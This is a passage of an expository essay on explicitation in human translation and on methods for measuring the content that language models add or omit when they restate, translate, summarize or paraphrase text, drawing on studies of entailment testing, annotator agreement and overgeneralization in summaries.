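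Becher then looked for the reason behind each change. Some changes were due to style. Translators into German often added *damit* ("thus"), which is common in German business writing, and translators into English often left it out.

The grammar and vocabulary of the two languages also mattered. German has the word *zwar*, roughly "it is true that", which signals that a "but" is coming. English has no direct equivalent, so a translator who wants natural German has to add the word even though nothing in the source prompts it. German word order also makes it easy to put a connective in the middle of a sentence. In English, "however" can be too prominent at the start of a sentence and awkward in the middle, which may be why some translators into English dropped *jedoch* ("however").

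Some constructions leave a translator almost no choice but to say more or less than the source. One English company reported that its divisions were sharing facilities, "saving tens of millions" in costs. German has no construction that matches this use of "saving", which suggests, without stating, that the sharing caused the savings. The translator wrote that the divisions share facilities "and thereby save" the money, which makes the connection more definite than in the English. Omitting "thereby" would have lost the suggestion of a cause.

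Translators also avoided unusual style. An English text listed three abilities without an "and" before the last one, for rhetorical effect, and the German translator added one.

A few additions did not fit any of these explanations. For example, translators into English sometimes inserted "however" or "therefore" where neither English style nor grammar gave them a reason to. Becher attributes these additions to a general effort to make the connections in a text clear.

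The study shows that many additions have ordinary causes, which weakens the case for explicitation caused by translation itself, but it does not quite prove that every addition has such a cause. Becher identified these causes in the same texts he uses them to explain, and he leaves testing their predictions on new texts to later studies. He ran no significance tests, and he advises readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt" because many of his decisions about what to count were subjective.

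One of those decisions concerned the sentence "The integration has given our management new strength". The German translator changed the subject to "the successfully completed integration process". Becher counts this as an explicitation, since his study also covered added nouns, adjectives and adverbs. The English sentence does not state that the integration was complete or successful, although a reader might guess both. His objection to Øverås's Saint Patrick example could apply here too, at least if nothing else in the letter supports the guess.

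Zufferey and Cartoni's *A multifactorial analysis of explicitation in translation* examined causal connectives and tested four possible influences on explicitation together: the source language, the target language, the connective and the relation it expresses. The connective had a significant effect, while the source and target languages had no overall influence. Explicitation also varied with the relation expressed, even for the same connective. Becher found a large difference between directions, but he counted connectives of all kinds in English and German, and words such as *zwar* and *damit* account for some of that difference. Both studies suggest that a single total for connectives can hide a lot of variation between individual words.

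### Risk and the translator's readers

Anthony Pym explains the remaining surplus by arguing that translators try to avoid risk. As Becher presents the argument, authors are paid for content and translators for communication. If readers can't follow a translated text, they tend to blame the translator, even when the original was just as obscure. Spelling out too much wastes a little paper and effort, but spelling out too little may cause a misunderstanding, so translators are safer being explicit when in doubt.

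Becher adds that translators usually write for readers from a different culture than the author's, who may lack knowledge that the author took for granted. He stresses that neither condition is unique to translation. A scientist writing for the general public takes a similar risk, and an immigrant writing about their country of origin also has readers who may lack background knowledge. On this view, translators explicitate for the same reasons as other writers but have those reasons more often.

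Some evidence suggests that translators add connectives deliberately to help readers. Birgitta Englund Dimitrova asked four professional translators, two translation students and three language students to translate a short Russian text into Swedish while thinking aloud. Becher quotes one participant who decided to add a "however" "so that the contrast becomes clearer". Another added one while remarking that it was not in the source. The professionals tended to add connectives in two places suited to them, while less experienced participants did so rarely or inconsistently. There were exceptions, including a professional who added none in either place. A study of nine people can only be suggestive, but it counts against the idea that explicitation is always subconscious.

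Other studies in Becher's review found that explicitation varies with the translator's aims. Gabriela Saldanha compared two translators of Spanish and Portuguese literature. Margaret Jull Costa, who wanted readers to enjoy a book without being interrupted by unfamiliar terms, explicitated more than Peter Bush, who was willing to challenge his readers. Rachel Weissbrod found that in the 1960s, translators of light English fiction into Hebrew explicitated more than translators of prestigious English fiction, partly because they regarded their readers as unsophisticated. The difference shrank during the 1970s as explicitation became less common in both kinds of fiction.

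*Re-examining Explicitation Hypothesis in Translation* (Hui and Li, 2025) compares how often ten Chinese versions of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* repeat characters' names. Because all ten have the same source, the differences must come from the translators, their editors, or the time and readership they wrote for. Hui and Li chose names because earlier studies had concentrated on grammatical links and paid little attention to repeated words or to children's literature.

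All this evidence is compatible with risk avoidance, but none of these studies measured risk. Jull Costa may have been thinking of her readers' enjoyment rather than possible complaints. Becher also proposes a different reason for the asymmetry, that adding a word is easier than removing one. He compares a sentence to a house, where a builder can add a pillar almost anywhere but must check that the roof will stay up before removing one. Under time pressure, a translator might leave a removable word in place because checking takes effort.

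The two explanations predict different results for texts where a misunderstanding would do no harm. If risk is the cause, additions and omissions should come closer to balance in these texts, and Becher suggests testing this. If adding is simply easier, the imbalance should persist, and perhaps grow when the translator has to hurry.

The argument from risk also depends on the additions being right. Adding "thereby" does almost no harm if sharing facilities really did save the money, but if the translator guessed wrong, the clearer sentence misleads more readers than the vague one would have. An assistant's restatement has the same weakness. A brief that expands "shorten the email" to "shorten the email but keep the greeting" is less likely to confuse a second model, but that model will keep the greeting even if the user wanted it gone.

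### What the counts settle

Adding the two directions together removes at least part of the effect of language differences, because if one language tends to use more words, translators should add words when translating into it and omit them when translating out of it. In Øverås's novels, the combined totals are 595 explicitations and 225 implicitations. For connectives, Becher's totals are 218 explicitations and 108 implicitations, including replacements. Professional translators in these two collections made texts more explicit at least twice as often as they made them less explicit. Øverås's ratio is less reliable because her definition is broad, but Becher's stricter study shows the same tendency.

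The Hungarian subjects and the French and Dutch connectives show that this surplus does not appear in every feature or language pair. Much of Becher's evidence also concerns words that make a connection clearer without adding much content. A total count of explicitations does not show how often translators add something like "successfully completed".

Scholars still disagree about whether the surplus is a universal of translation. Some defend the term as meaning a universal tendency, which allows for exceptions. Becher asks whether such a tendency would have to appear in 90%, 80% or 70% of translation corpora to qualify. He argues that researchers should stop looking for universals and find out which conditions lead translators to add or remove information. He attributes the surplus to risk, distance from the reader and the effort of cutting, so he would expect it in any rewriting done under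 those conditions, including within one language.

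## How to count what a restatement adds

Language models often write under the conditions that Becher blames for the surplus in translations. But collecting briefs with extra details would not show that models add more than people do. The disputes about translation suggest what a better study would need.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair study counts omissions as well as additions, which Chen's count of Chinese connectives did not do. It also reports rates with suitable denominators, which Kenny's percentages for "that" lack.

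A model's additions should be compared with those of people who do the same task. Both a model and a person might add a deadline to a brief because briefs usually have one. The people need the same requests, background information and instructions as the model. They should write their own versions rather than correct the model's, since Kruger suggested that editing may affect explicitness less than writing a new text does.

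Genre and instructions can make two sets of texts differ, as the German magazine's style guide may have done. Comparing briefs that a model wrote under a developer's instructions with people's chat messages wouldn't show how much of the difference came from the model itself.

The format also forces some additions, as grammar does in translation. If a purchase form requires an entry for maximum price, the model has to fill it in even when the buyer never mentioned a price. If the model enters $200, a researcher should record the form's requirement separately from the model's choice of that amount, especially if the form would have accepted "no limit".

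### Additions, omissions and the net figure

The following numbers are invented. A model and a group of people restate the same 100 requests, and annotators count every claim that a restatement adds or leaves out.

| Invented figures | Additions | Omissions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| People | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The model made 40 additions, while people doing the same task made 30. The model's restatements gained 15 claims overall and the people's gained 5, so the model's excess over people is 10 claims.

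However, the net figure, additions minus omissions, is just the number of claims in the restatements minus the number in the requests, so a researcher could calculate it without comparing any restatement with its request. A model that replaced every claim with a false one would have a net figure of zero. Net figures can also hide a difference in additions. If the people had left out only 15 claims, their net figure would be 15, the same as the model's, even though the model would still have made ten more additions. Leaving out a greeting doesn't make up for inventing a deadline, so a study of unrequested interpretation should report additions and omissions separately.

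The excess could also be due to chance. If additions and omissions occurred independently and at steady rates, the standard error of the excess (the typical size of its chance variation) would be the square root of 40 + 25 + 30 + 25, or about 11, so an excess of 10 would be very weak evidence of a difference. With 1,000 requests and the same rates, the excess would be 100, with a standard error of about 35, and would be much harder to attribute to chance.

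### Testing entailment in both directions

Counting by hand is slow, so a researcher might use a textual entailment program, which classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *Focus On Facts* (2026) treats each text as a set of facts, so the first text entails the second if it contains all of the second's facts. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", even though the second sentence omits the shirt. A restatement that dropped half the request could therefore pass a test of whether the request entails the restatement, so the researcher also has to test whether the restatement entails the request.

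| Request entails restatement | Restatement entails request | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same content |
| Yes | No | Something omitted |
| No | Yes | Something added |
| No | No | Both, or a claim changed |

Entailment holds between statements, so the researcher must first turn a request such as "Can you shorten this email?" into a statement such as "The user wants this email shortened". This step is itself a restatement, though usually a harmless one.

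A restatement can fail the test without adding anything. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) sorts neutral pairs by the main reason for the verdict. Additional content is one reason, but the two texts may also be unrelated, give the participants different roles, or differ in what a "not" or a "might" applies to. For example, "The landlord wants a shorter email" fails because it names the wrong person.

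The opposite error is more serious here, because a program may accept a plausible inference as entailed. Researchers usually build and grade these programs with labels from human annotators, who mark what they think follows from a text. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy". *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) gives the example of inferring that a woman with a big grin has most likely not been shot. Most readers would agree, but the grin doesn't guarantee it. A program that follows such labels might also accept that the user wants to stay on good terms with the landlord, and the researcher would then record no addition.

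The wording of the test can make it stricter or looser. *Hey, guess what* (2026) includes several prompts for a model that judges entailment. One has examples in which "Mary makes a reservation" entails that she provides a time but not that she plans to go. Another has the model judge whether death or the apocalypse is the only way the second statement could be false, with falling asleep and then waking up as an example. Either threshold is defensible, but they would give different counts for the same restatements, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

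The plausibility of an inference also needs to be judged separately at each level of detail. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives examples: it is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does, and that a baby fits inside a shoebox but not that a person does. Similarly, it may be plausible that the tenant wants the landlord to do something about the noise, but not that the tenant wants a neighbour evicted.

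Models occasionally make errors even when comparing identical texts. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a test that asked models whether mathematical statements entailed themselves. For one of 180 such pairs, a model answered "neutral", explaining that there was no inference to draw because both sentences conveyed the same information. Running a program on pairs of identical texts is an easy way to estimate how many additions it will report where there are none.

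Wang and Jiang (2024) used entailment to test translation universals. They compared 500 English texts with their Chinese translations, and the translations with 500 texts originally written in Chinese. For example, "the cat devours the mouse" entails "the cat eats the mouse" because "devour" is more specific. To measure this specificity, they calculated each verb's distance from the most general verb above it in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They treated a greater distance as greater explicitness. They also used programs to label the role of each part of a sentence, such as who acts.

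By this measure, verbs in the translations were more explicit than those in the English sources, but they hardly differed from those in the Chinese originals. Much of the difference from English came from how often English uses "be". For example, one translator rendered "it has been a steady slide" with a Chinese verb for "decline". The verb became more specific, but the English noun "slide" already expressed the decline. Translations also had more agents and more discourse markers (words that link or frame statements) than either the sources or the Chinese originals. This is better evidence of explicitation, since neither language's habits alone would easily explain it. However, Wang and Jiang compared averages across collections and did not test whether each source sentence entailed its translation, so their method can't identify an unsupported addition in a particular text.

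### Splitting a restatement into claims

An entailment test on a whole brief gives the same result whether the model added one detail or ten. To count the additions, a researcher can split the brief into single claims and test each against the request. But "The landlord makes the repair by Friday" could count as one claim or as two, the repair and the deadline. A model that adds the same content as a person can therefore appear to add twice as much if its brief is split more finely.

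De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, show how much such counts can vary with the model used. They had two older models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, extract the stated and implied claims from 30 short passages, half describing social situations and half giving factual premises. Mistral extracted a median of 9 claims per social passage and 12 per factual one, while GPT extracted 6 and 5. GPT's output had no equivalent for 55% of Mistral's claims from the social passages and 76% of those from the factual ones.

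The models had to infer claims as well as split up stated ones, so splitting alone would probably cause less disagreement. A researcher can also reduce the problem by using one program to split all the restatements, with no labels showing which ones people wrote. The number of additions counted would still depend on the program, but the comparison between models and people would be fairer.

### Additions that the context supports

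Even with a perfect split, a supported claim may not be what the user meant. In *WeFair*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a model that rewrites search queries for short videos in the Chinese app WeChat, where the model also receives the person's recent searches and viewing history. They define hallucination as adding information that neither the query nor this context supports, and intent drift as a change or addition that the context supports but that differs from what the person currently needs.

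In the main example, someone searches for "crepe cake". Their recent searches suggest an interest in videos of people eating cake, while their older history includes recipe tutorials.

| Rewritten query | Support in the history | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Crepe cake eating videos | Recent searches | Correct |
| How to make crepe cake | Older recipe tutorials | Intent drift |
| Dairy-free crepe cake recipe | None for "dairy-free" | Hallucination |

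"How to make" is based on what the person once watched, but it changes the task from watching someone eat to learning a recipe. The dairy-free query also changes the task, but Ren and colleagues count it only as hallucination, so their figures for intent drift leave out some rewrites that changed the task.

All 14 systems tested produced intent drift more often than hallucination. Gemini-3.1-Pro, for example, produced intent drift in 4.16% of the queries that needed rewriting and hallucination in 0.78%. An evaluator who checked only whether the context supported each rewrite would have missed most of these errors.

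These figures also depend on which queries are counted. Gemini rewrote only 76.5% of the queries that needed it, and a query left unchanged can't drift. The team's two-billion-parameter model rewrote 94.5% of them, and 5.36% of the queries ended in drift. Among the queries each system rewrote, the drift rate was about 5.4% for Gemini and 5.7% for the smaller model, so most of Gemini's apparent advantage disappears.

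In another case, someone who had searched for a particular city's education bureau then typed "education account". The system rewrote this as "Education Bureau video account". "Bureau" was a good guess, but the rewrite left out the city, and the account the person wanted was missing from the top results. The missing city counts as an omission only if the source includes the earlier searches as well as the query.

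### People and models as annotators

People can also mark the spans of a restatement that add something. This shows where the additions are, but annotators have to agree on where each one starts and ends. One annotator may mark only "by Friday" while another marks the whole clause about the repair. Annotators also have to go back to the request and mark any details the restatement left out, because those have no span in the restatement. And a phrase such as "so that" can add a purpose the user never mentioned, even when every claim it connects is accurate.

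A harder problem is that people disagree about which inferences a text supports, and detecting inferences in summaries automatically requires the same judgement. De Santis and colleagues asked people to label extracted claims, rather than spans, as factual, deducible or wrong. On average, 83% of people chose the majority label for the social passages. That average fell to 65% when they judged whether a model had been right to discard an inference.

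People were also more lenient than the models when judging claims about social situations. Mistral rejected about 22% of its own candidate claims from those passages as wrong, while people, by majority vote, rejected 7%. For the factual passages, the difference between models and people was not statistically significant. University students judged the social passages and paid online workers judged the factual ones, so part of this contrast may come from the annotators. A model used as a judge might report more additions in a message about a landlord than people would.

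Model judges can agree closely with people if they have good evidence. Ren and colleagues' judge matched human reviewers 96.6% of the time on 500 of Gemini's responses. But this judge could also see what the user did next, including how they reworded the search themselves. Someone judging a brief about an email usually has no such record of what the user wanted.

High agreement can also be misleading when a label is rare. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label conversations between people and ChatGPT. One label recorded whether the assistant had stated its interpretation. The two models agreed on this label in 96% of cases, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.22.

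Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed agreement. C is the agreement expected if each annotator applied the label at their usual rate but to conversations chosen at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With P at 0.96 and kappa at 0.22, C must be about 0.95.

Chance agreement is so high because almost every conversation lacks the label. If both models applied it equally often, the figures work out to about 2.6% of conversations each. Out of 1,000 conversations, each model would label about 26, but only about 6 would get the label from both. The models would also agree on about 954 conversations that neither labeled. An annotator that never applied the label would agree with either model about 97% of the time, which is more often than the two models agreed with each other.

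The label's rarity explains the high raw agreement but not the low kappa. Whether the assistant acknowledged a correction is also an uncommon label, but it had 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.81. The models had more trouble with labels that require judging what the user wanted, with a kappa of 0.20 for whether the assistant made a silent assumption and 0.10 for whether it delivered more than the user asked for.

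These low kappa values make it hard to interpret changes over time. When Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 2,000 of the original prompts, the share of responses labelled as delivering too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%, while the share labelled as making silent assumptions fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. Newer models may well do more than users ask, but with agreement this low, the increase might simply reflect longer answers. Both annotators were also models, so even a high kappa would not show that people would apply the labels the same way.

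### Counting errors in both directions

In *MultivationBench*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error in a related task. They gave eight models illustrated stories and asked why a character acted as they did. The models chose from a list of motives, more than one of which could be correct according to human annotators. A motive that only the model chose was a false positive, or over-interpretation, and one that only the annotators chose was a false negative, or under-interpretation.

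Most of the stronger models made more false positives than false negatives. Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-3-Flash made nearly three times as many. Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2-vl was the most extreme, with more than 31,000 false positives and about 7,000 false negatives. As with the net figure for restatements, false positives minus false negatives equals the number of motives the model chose minus the number it should have chosen. Over the benchmark's 16,092 questions, Nemotron chose an average of about one and a half motives too many per question.

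Chung and colleagues suggest that models fail to revise earlier interpretations as a story unfolds. The counts fit that explanation but also fit a simpler one, that a model allowed to choose several answers tends to choose too many. A model restating a request has no list to choose from, so it might behave differently.

On one group of the benchmark's questions about characters' motives, three graduate students who had not helped decide the correct answers chose exactly the right motives 78.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the best model. Choosing a wrong motive and missing a right one both lower this score, so it shows that people were more accurate but not whether they also tended to choose too many motives. A researcher would also need the students' false positives and false negatives to tell whether models over-interpret more than people do.

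## What models add when they translate, summarize and paraphrase texts

Much of the evidence on what models add comes from tasks where they reword a finished text, such as an article or a conversation, rather than a user's request. Additions are easier to spot in a translation than in a summary, because a translation should keep nearly everything in the source.

### Small additions in translations

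Language models sometimes add a few fluent words that fit the context so well that a reader may not notice them. Earlier translation programs tended to fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating one word dozens of times. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, give an example of such an addition from their work at a commercial translation provider. An English sentence described the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a threat to peace, and the Dutch translation replaced "its" with "North Korea's".

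The guess may well be right. If an earlier sentence named North Korea, the translation only states what "its" refers to, and Becher would count the addition as an explicitation. But on its own, the sentence could also be about Iran. Vasileva and Sim classify the addition as a hallucination and note that it could be politically insensitive.

They also examined 197 English segments that models had translated into Italian in 2023 and that professional translators had commented on. The models had added content in 22 of them (11%). Translators may comment more often when something is wrong, so the rate for ordinary output could be lower.

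Some of the additions were small embellishments. A view of the sea became "breathtaking", and a large colour screen also became "bright". In Italian, "At least give us an option to see the newest comments first" became "Please give us the option". This last case is close to an assistant restating a request. The user still wants the same feature, but the complaint has become a polite request.

Vasileva and Sim tried to find such additions automatically. Their program matches each word of the translation to words in the source and flags any run of two or more words without a match. It found 17 of the 22 additions and missed five single-word ones, such as "breathtaking". It also raised 59 false alarms, so only 22% of its warnings were correct. Some came from ordinary differences between the languages. For example, the Italian for "kids get 56 pieces" uses a phrase meaning "will have at their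 disposal". Another detector, which scores translation quality, raised no false alarms on these segments but found only about 4 of the 22 additions.

Only 3 of the 59 false alarms were explicitations of the kind a good human translator might make. Elsewhere, Vasileva and Sim give examples of such explicitations. One translation turned the British "A&E" into the Italian for "emergency room", and another rendered "Al's was around the corner" as "Al's shop was around the corner". They consider "shop" correct, though the sentence alone could also describe a bar.

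In this sample, unwanted additions outnumbered helpful ones 22 to 3. The comparison is rough because the program would not have flagged one-word helpful additions. The translations also date from 2023, and some newer models are better at adding useful explanations.

Models can also stay too close to the source. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked expert translators to mark passages that copied the source's wording or sentence structure too closely. One model translated a German phrase as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". In over 40% of GPT-4's translations, the experts marked more than a fifth of the text, which was the study's threshold for counting a document as significantly affected.

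Asking for a more natural style did not reliably help. Having GPT-4 polish its own translations worked better, reducing the share of affected translations from 43% to 25%. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the example translations used in training. Experts found the same fault in 34% of sampled German-English examples and 40% of sampled English-Chinese ones. Training smaller models on polished examples instead made their translations more natural, which supports this explanation.

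Newer models seem to have improved in this respect. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) compared GPT-5 with an older translation program on 600 lines of film and television subtitles. GPT-5 had fewer problems of every kind they tagged. But they had picked lines that the older program translated unnaturally, which favours GPT-5. GPT-5 also made some meanings more explicit than they were in the original. Where a character says of a house that "it's got good bones", GPT-5 wrote in Swedish that it has good basic prerequisites.

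A model can copy the structure of a sentence exactly and still add content, for example by writing "North Korea's" for "its". But the results on literalism are evidence against the idea that rewording always makes a model spell things out. GPT-4 departed further from the source when asked to polish than when asked to translate, so the way a developer describes the task may matter as much as the model.

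### When human translators explain

Human translators also add explanations, including what Klaudy calls pragmatic explicitation. Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023), in *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, searched Wikipedia for such additions. They had translators check the likely cases among about 80,000 sentence pairs, each matching English with French, Polish or Spanish. The translators confirmed 227, or 0.3% of the pairs. For example, "la Sambre" became "the Sambre river", and "Dominique de Villepin" became "the former French Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin".

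The rate is low partly because of how Han and colleagues searched. They looked only for extra words near names, left out names that are famous worldwide, and had translators check only the names tied to one country for each language. They also couldn't tell whether a Wikipedia sentence was translated or written independently. The true rate of explanatory additions is therefore probably higher than 0.3%.

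*PETra* (Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 sentence pairs with such explanations, mostly from translated TED talks and some from the European Parliament. The pairs contain 3,754 explicitations. Nearly half (46%) convert or explain units, school years, institutions and the like, as when 15,000 feet becomes 4,500 metres. Another 26% concern names. For instance, a Dutch translator explained that Yellowstone is a nature park in the US known for its geysers. Only 8% fall into a remaining category of added information, as when a speaker says "here" and the translator writes "in the US and not in India".

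Translators also explain different things depending on the target language. European translators usually convert American units to metric, while translators into Hebrew and Arabic often keep the original units but explain unfamiliar concepts more.

Most of these additions give readers a fact that the original audience already had, but "breathtaking" adds no such fact. People also embellish, as the battered pot lid in Øverås's novels shows. Both teams searched for cultural explanations and would have ignored a human translator's "breathtaking", so their results don't show that only models embellish.

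### Inferences in summaries of conversations

Summarizing a conversation requires working out how the remarks fit together, which gives a model more chances to include its own inferences. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) compares summaries by GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca-13B with summaries by BART, an older model trained specifically for the task. GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B received only a one-line instruction to summarize the dialogue.

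In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. She asks "What about Johnny?", and they argue about who will pick him up from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". He probably is, but neither of them says so, and he could be Betsy's son from an earlier relationship. Ferracane and colleagues call this a "circumstantial inference", a statement that the conversation makes plausible but gives no direct evidence for. They link it to Grice's maxim of Quantity, because parents have no reason to tell each other whose child they are talking about.

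The category also includes riskier guesses. In another conversation, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron's reply begins with "Honey". The summary describes Peyton as a daughter. Ferracane and colleagues also find this plausible, but people call their partners "honey" too, as Greg does when he greets Betsy.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency with the conversation. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors in the two language models' summaries, compared with 1% of the errors in BART's. If GPT-4's errors included the same share of these inferences, and each faulty summary had just one error, about 9% of its summaries would contain such an inference.

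Differences in other kinds of errors can't explain such a large gap. These percentages are shares of errors, so a model that makes fewer errors of other kinds would have a higher share even with the same number of inferences. But BART would have needed 38 times as many errors as the language models to produce as many circumstantial inferences, and Alpaca's summaries were inconsistent more often than BART's.

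The boundaries of the category are less certain. Two linguists marked the errors, and they scored about 67% on a measure of how well their marked passages matched. Their instructions excluded common knowledge and logical inferences, so each had to decide whether something like "their son" was logical enough to leave unmarked. One of the study's authors, working alone, then sorted the errors into types. Ferracane and colleagues also point out that how much an inference matters depends on the setting. A doctor's notes that infer diabetes from talk about blood sugar could do more harm than a wrong guess about a family.

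Automatic error detectors did poorly on the language models' summaries. Ferracane and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing scores 50%. Four older detectors scored between 40% and 50%. Asking ChatGPT whether the summary was consistent gave 60% to 62%. The best method, which gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, reached 70%, compared with 76% on summaries by older programs. Even so, it found only 31% of the passages that the linguists had marked, and the linguists had marked only 36% of the passages it flagged.

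GPT-4 and Alpaca are long out of date. Studies of newer models have used other kinds of text, and they suggest that some of these models depart further from the source than older ones did.

### Stronger claims from fewer words

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models, the newest from early 2025. It checked whether the conclusions in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles were broader than those in the original texts. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

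One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". The model added "safe" to that conclusion, but much of the change comes from what it left out, including the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

A model can strengthen a claim just by leaving out a qualifier that limits where the claim applies, as when it shortens "The drug works in mice" to "The drug works". Leaving out a detail about a single case weakens the claim instead. "A patient recovered" is a weaker claim than "A patient in Leeds recovered", because a recovery anywhere would make it true.

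The same thing can happen to an instruction. If a user writes "Delete the old drafts in the test folder" and the assistant restates this as "Delete the old drafts", the shorter version covers more files. A program that looks for unmatched words won't flag the change, because every word of the restatement is in the request. Testing entailment in both directions can detect the added content, because an order to delete all the old drafts covers those in the test folder, but the original request doesn't cover the others.

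Peters and Chin-Yee's main result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These are net figures, calculated by subtracting the number of abstracts with a broad conclusion from the number of summaries with one. They also counted changes in each direction for 100 medical abstracts, of which 80 had only limited conclusions and 20 had a broad one.

| Model | Prompt | Made broader (of 80) | Made narrower (of 20) |
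|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Plain | 71 | 2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Asks for accuracy | 73 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Plain | 48 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Asks for accuracy | 61 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Plain | 29 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Asks for accuracy | 67 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plain | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Asks for accuracy | 8 | 4 |

The two columns have to be divided by different totals, as with Kenny's counts of "that". With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the abstracts it could have broadened and narrowed 15% of those it could have narrowed, a clear tendency to broaden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%. It broadened more abstracts than it narrowed mainly because four times as many could be broadened. The gap was wider for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 28% and 10%, but only 20 abstracts could be narrowed, so a difference of one or two summaries changes the narrowing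 percentages a lot.

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the study, a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they didn't test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the prompt led models to write longer summaries, with more sentences in which a broad claim could appear. A single broad claim was enough for a summary to be counted as broad.

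The results also depended on temperature, a setting developers can adjust to make a model's output more or less random. At zero, where the model nearly always chooses its most likely next word, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with people on the same texts, which few studies of added content do. They took expert summaries of 100 medical articles from NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, as in the experts' summaries.

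This is good evidence that these models differ from careful specialists, though not necessarily from people in general. The specialists wrote for other doctors, and medical journals often prefer the past tense, which by itself would lower their count. Some of the changes were also mild. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and an older ChatGPT model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which many readers would accept as a fair summary.

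Strengthened claims are also easy to miss when the surrounding text has changed. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted a single change in a text's certainty, frequency or precision and asked four models whether the meaning was still the same. The models wrongly said yes more often, by 23 to 60 percentage points, when the surrounding prose had also been rewritten, even though the altered sentence was kept word for word. A short checklist of the commitments to look for reduced these errors by 24 to 76 points. Because Kaliutau planted the changes, the experiment doesn't show how often models make them unprompted.

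### Paraphrase and editing in one language

An assistant usually restates a request in the language the user wrote it in, so paraphrasing and editing are the closest comparisons. Few studies measure how much content models add when they paraphrase or edit, and several that seem relevant measure something slightly different.

In the study closest to this question, *German4All*, Anschütz, Pham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase German Wikipedia paragraphs at five levels, from easy language for people with reading difficulties to academic language for experts. Sixteen native speakers rated how often the paraphrases contained information missing from the original. The raters reported the most additions at the harder levels, mainly embellishments and facts. At the easiest level, the additions were more often explanations or definitions.

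In one example, the original says that the Greta Van Fleet album "From the Fires" won a Grammy. The easiest version first explains that the Grammys are an award ceremony with a prize for rock albums. The academic version adds that the winner "succeeded in prevailing over its competitors", which only repeats that it won.

The explanations resemble human translators' pragmatic explicitations because they help readers who may not know what the Grammys are. The embellishments add nothing useful, except perhaps an academic tone. An assistant that turns a casual message into a formal brief might add similar padding, and some of it could change what the user asked for.

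Anschütz and colleagues' ratings covered only 15 paragraphs, each in five versions. Agreement on how often information was added averaged 0.40 on a measure similar to kappa and ranged from 0.05 to 0.67 across groups of raters. The prompt also told the model to adapt the text to different readers, which invited some of the additions. These results suggest that the intended reader affects what a model adds, but they don't show how often models add information when asked only to paraphrase.

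Models may change a text's meaning even when the task leaves them little freedom. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people wrote in 2021, before language models were widely available. Even when the instructions allowed only grammar edits, the models altered the meaning significantly. But a change of meaning may come from an addition, an omission or a substitution, so this result doesn't establish that the models added content.

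*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an example in which a model that was supposed to improve an argument replaced the phrase "ways to avoid the situation of" with a whole sentence about adoption options. People rated this edit among the least like normal human editing, so it shows that models can add content like this, but not how often they do.

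*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) separates deleted content from altered content in documents that models edited repeatedly. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most of the rest of the damage by the Claude models was content that they had distorted or invented.

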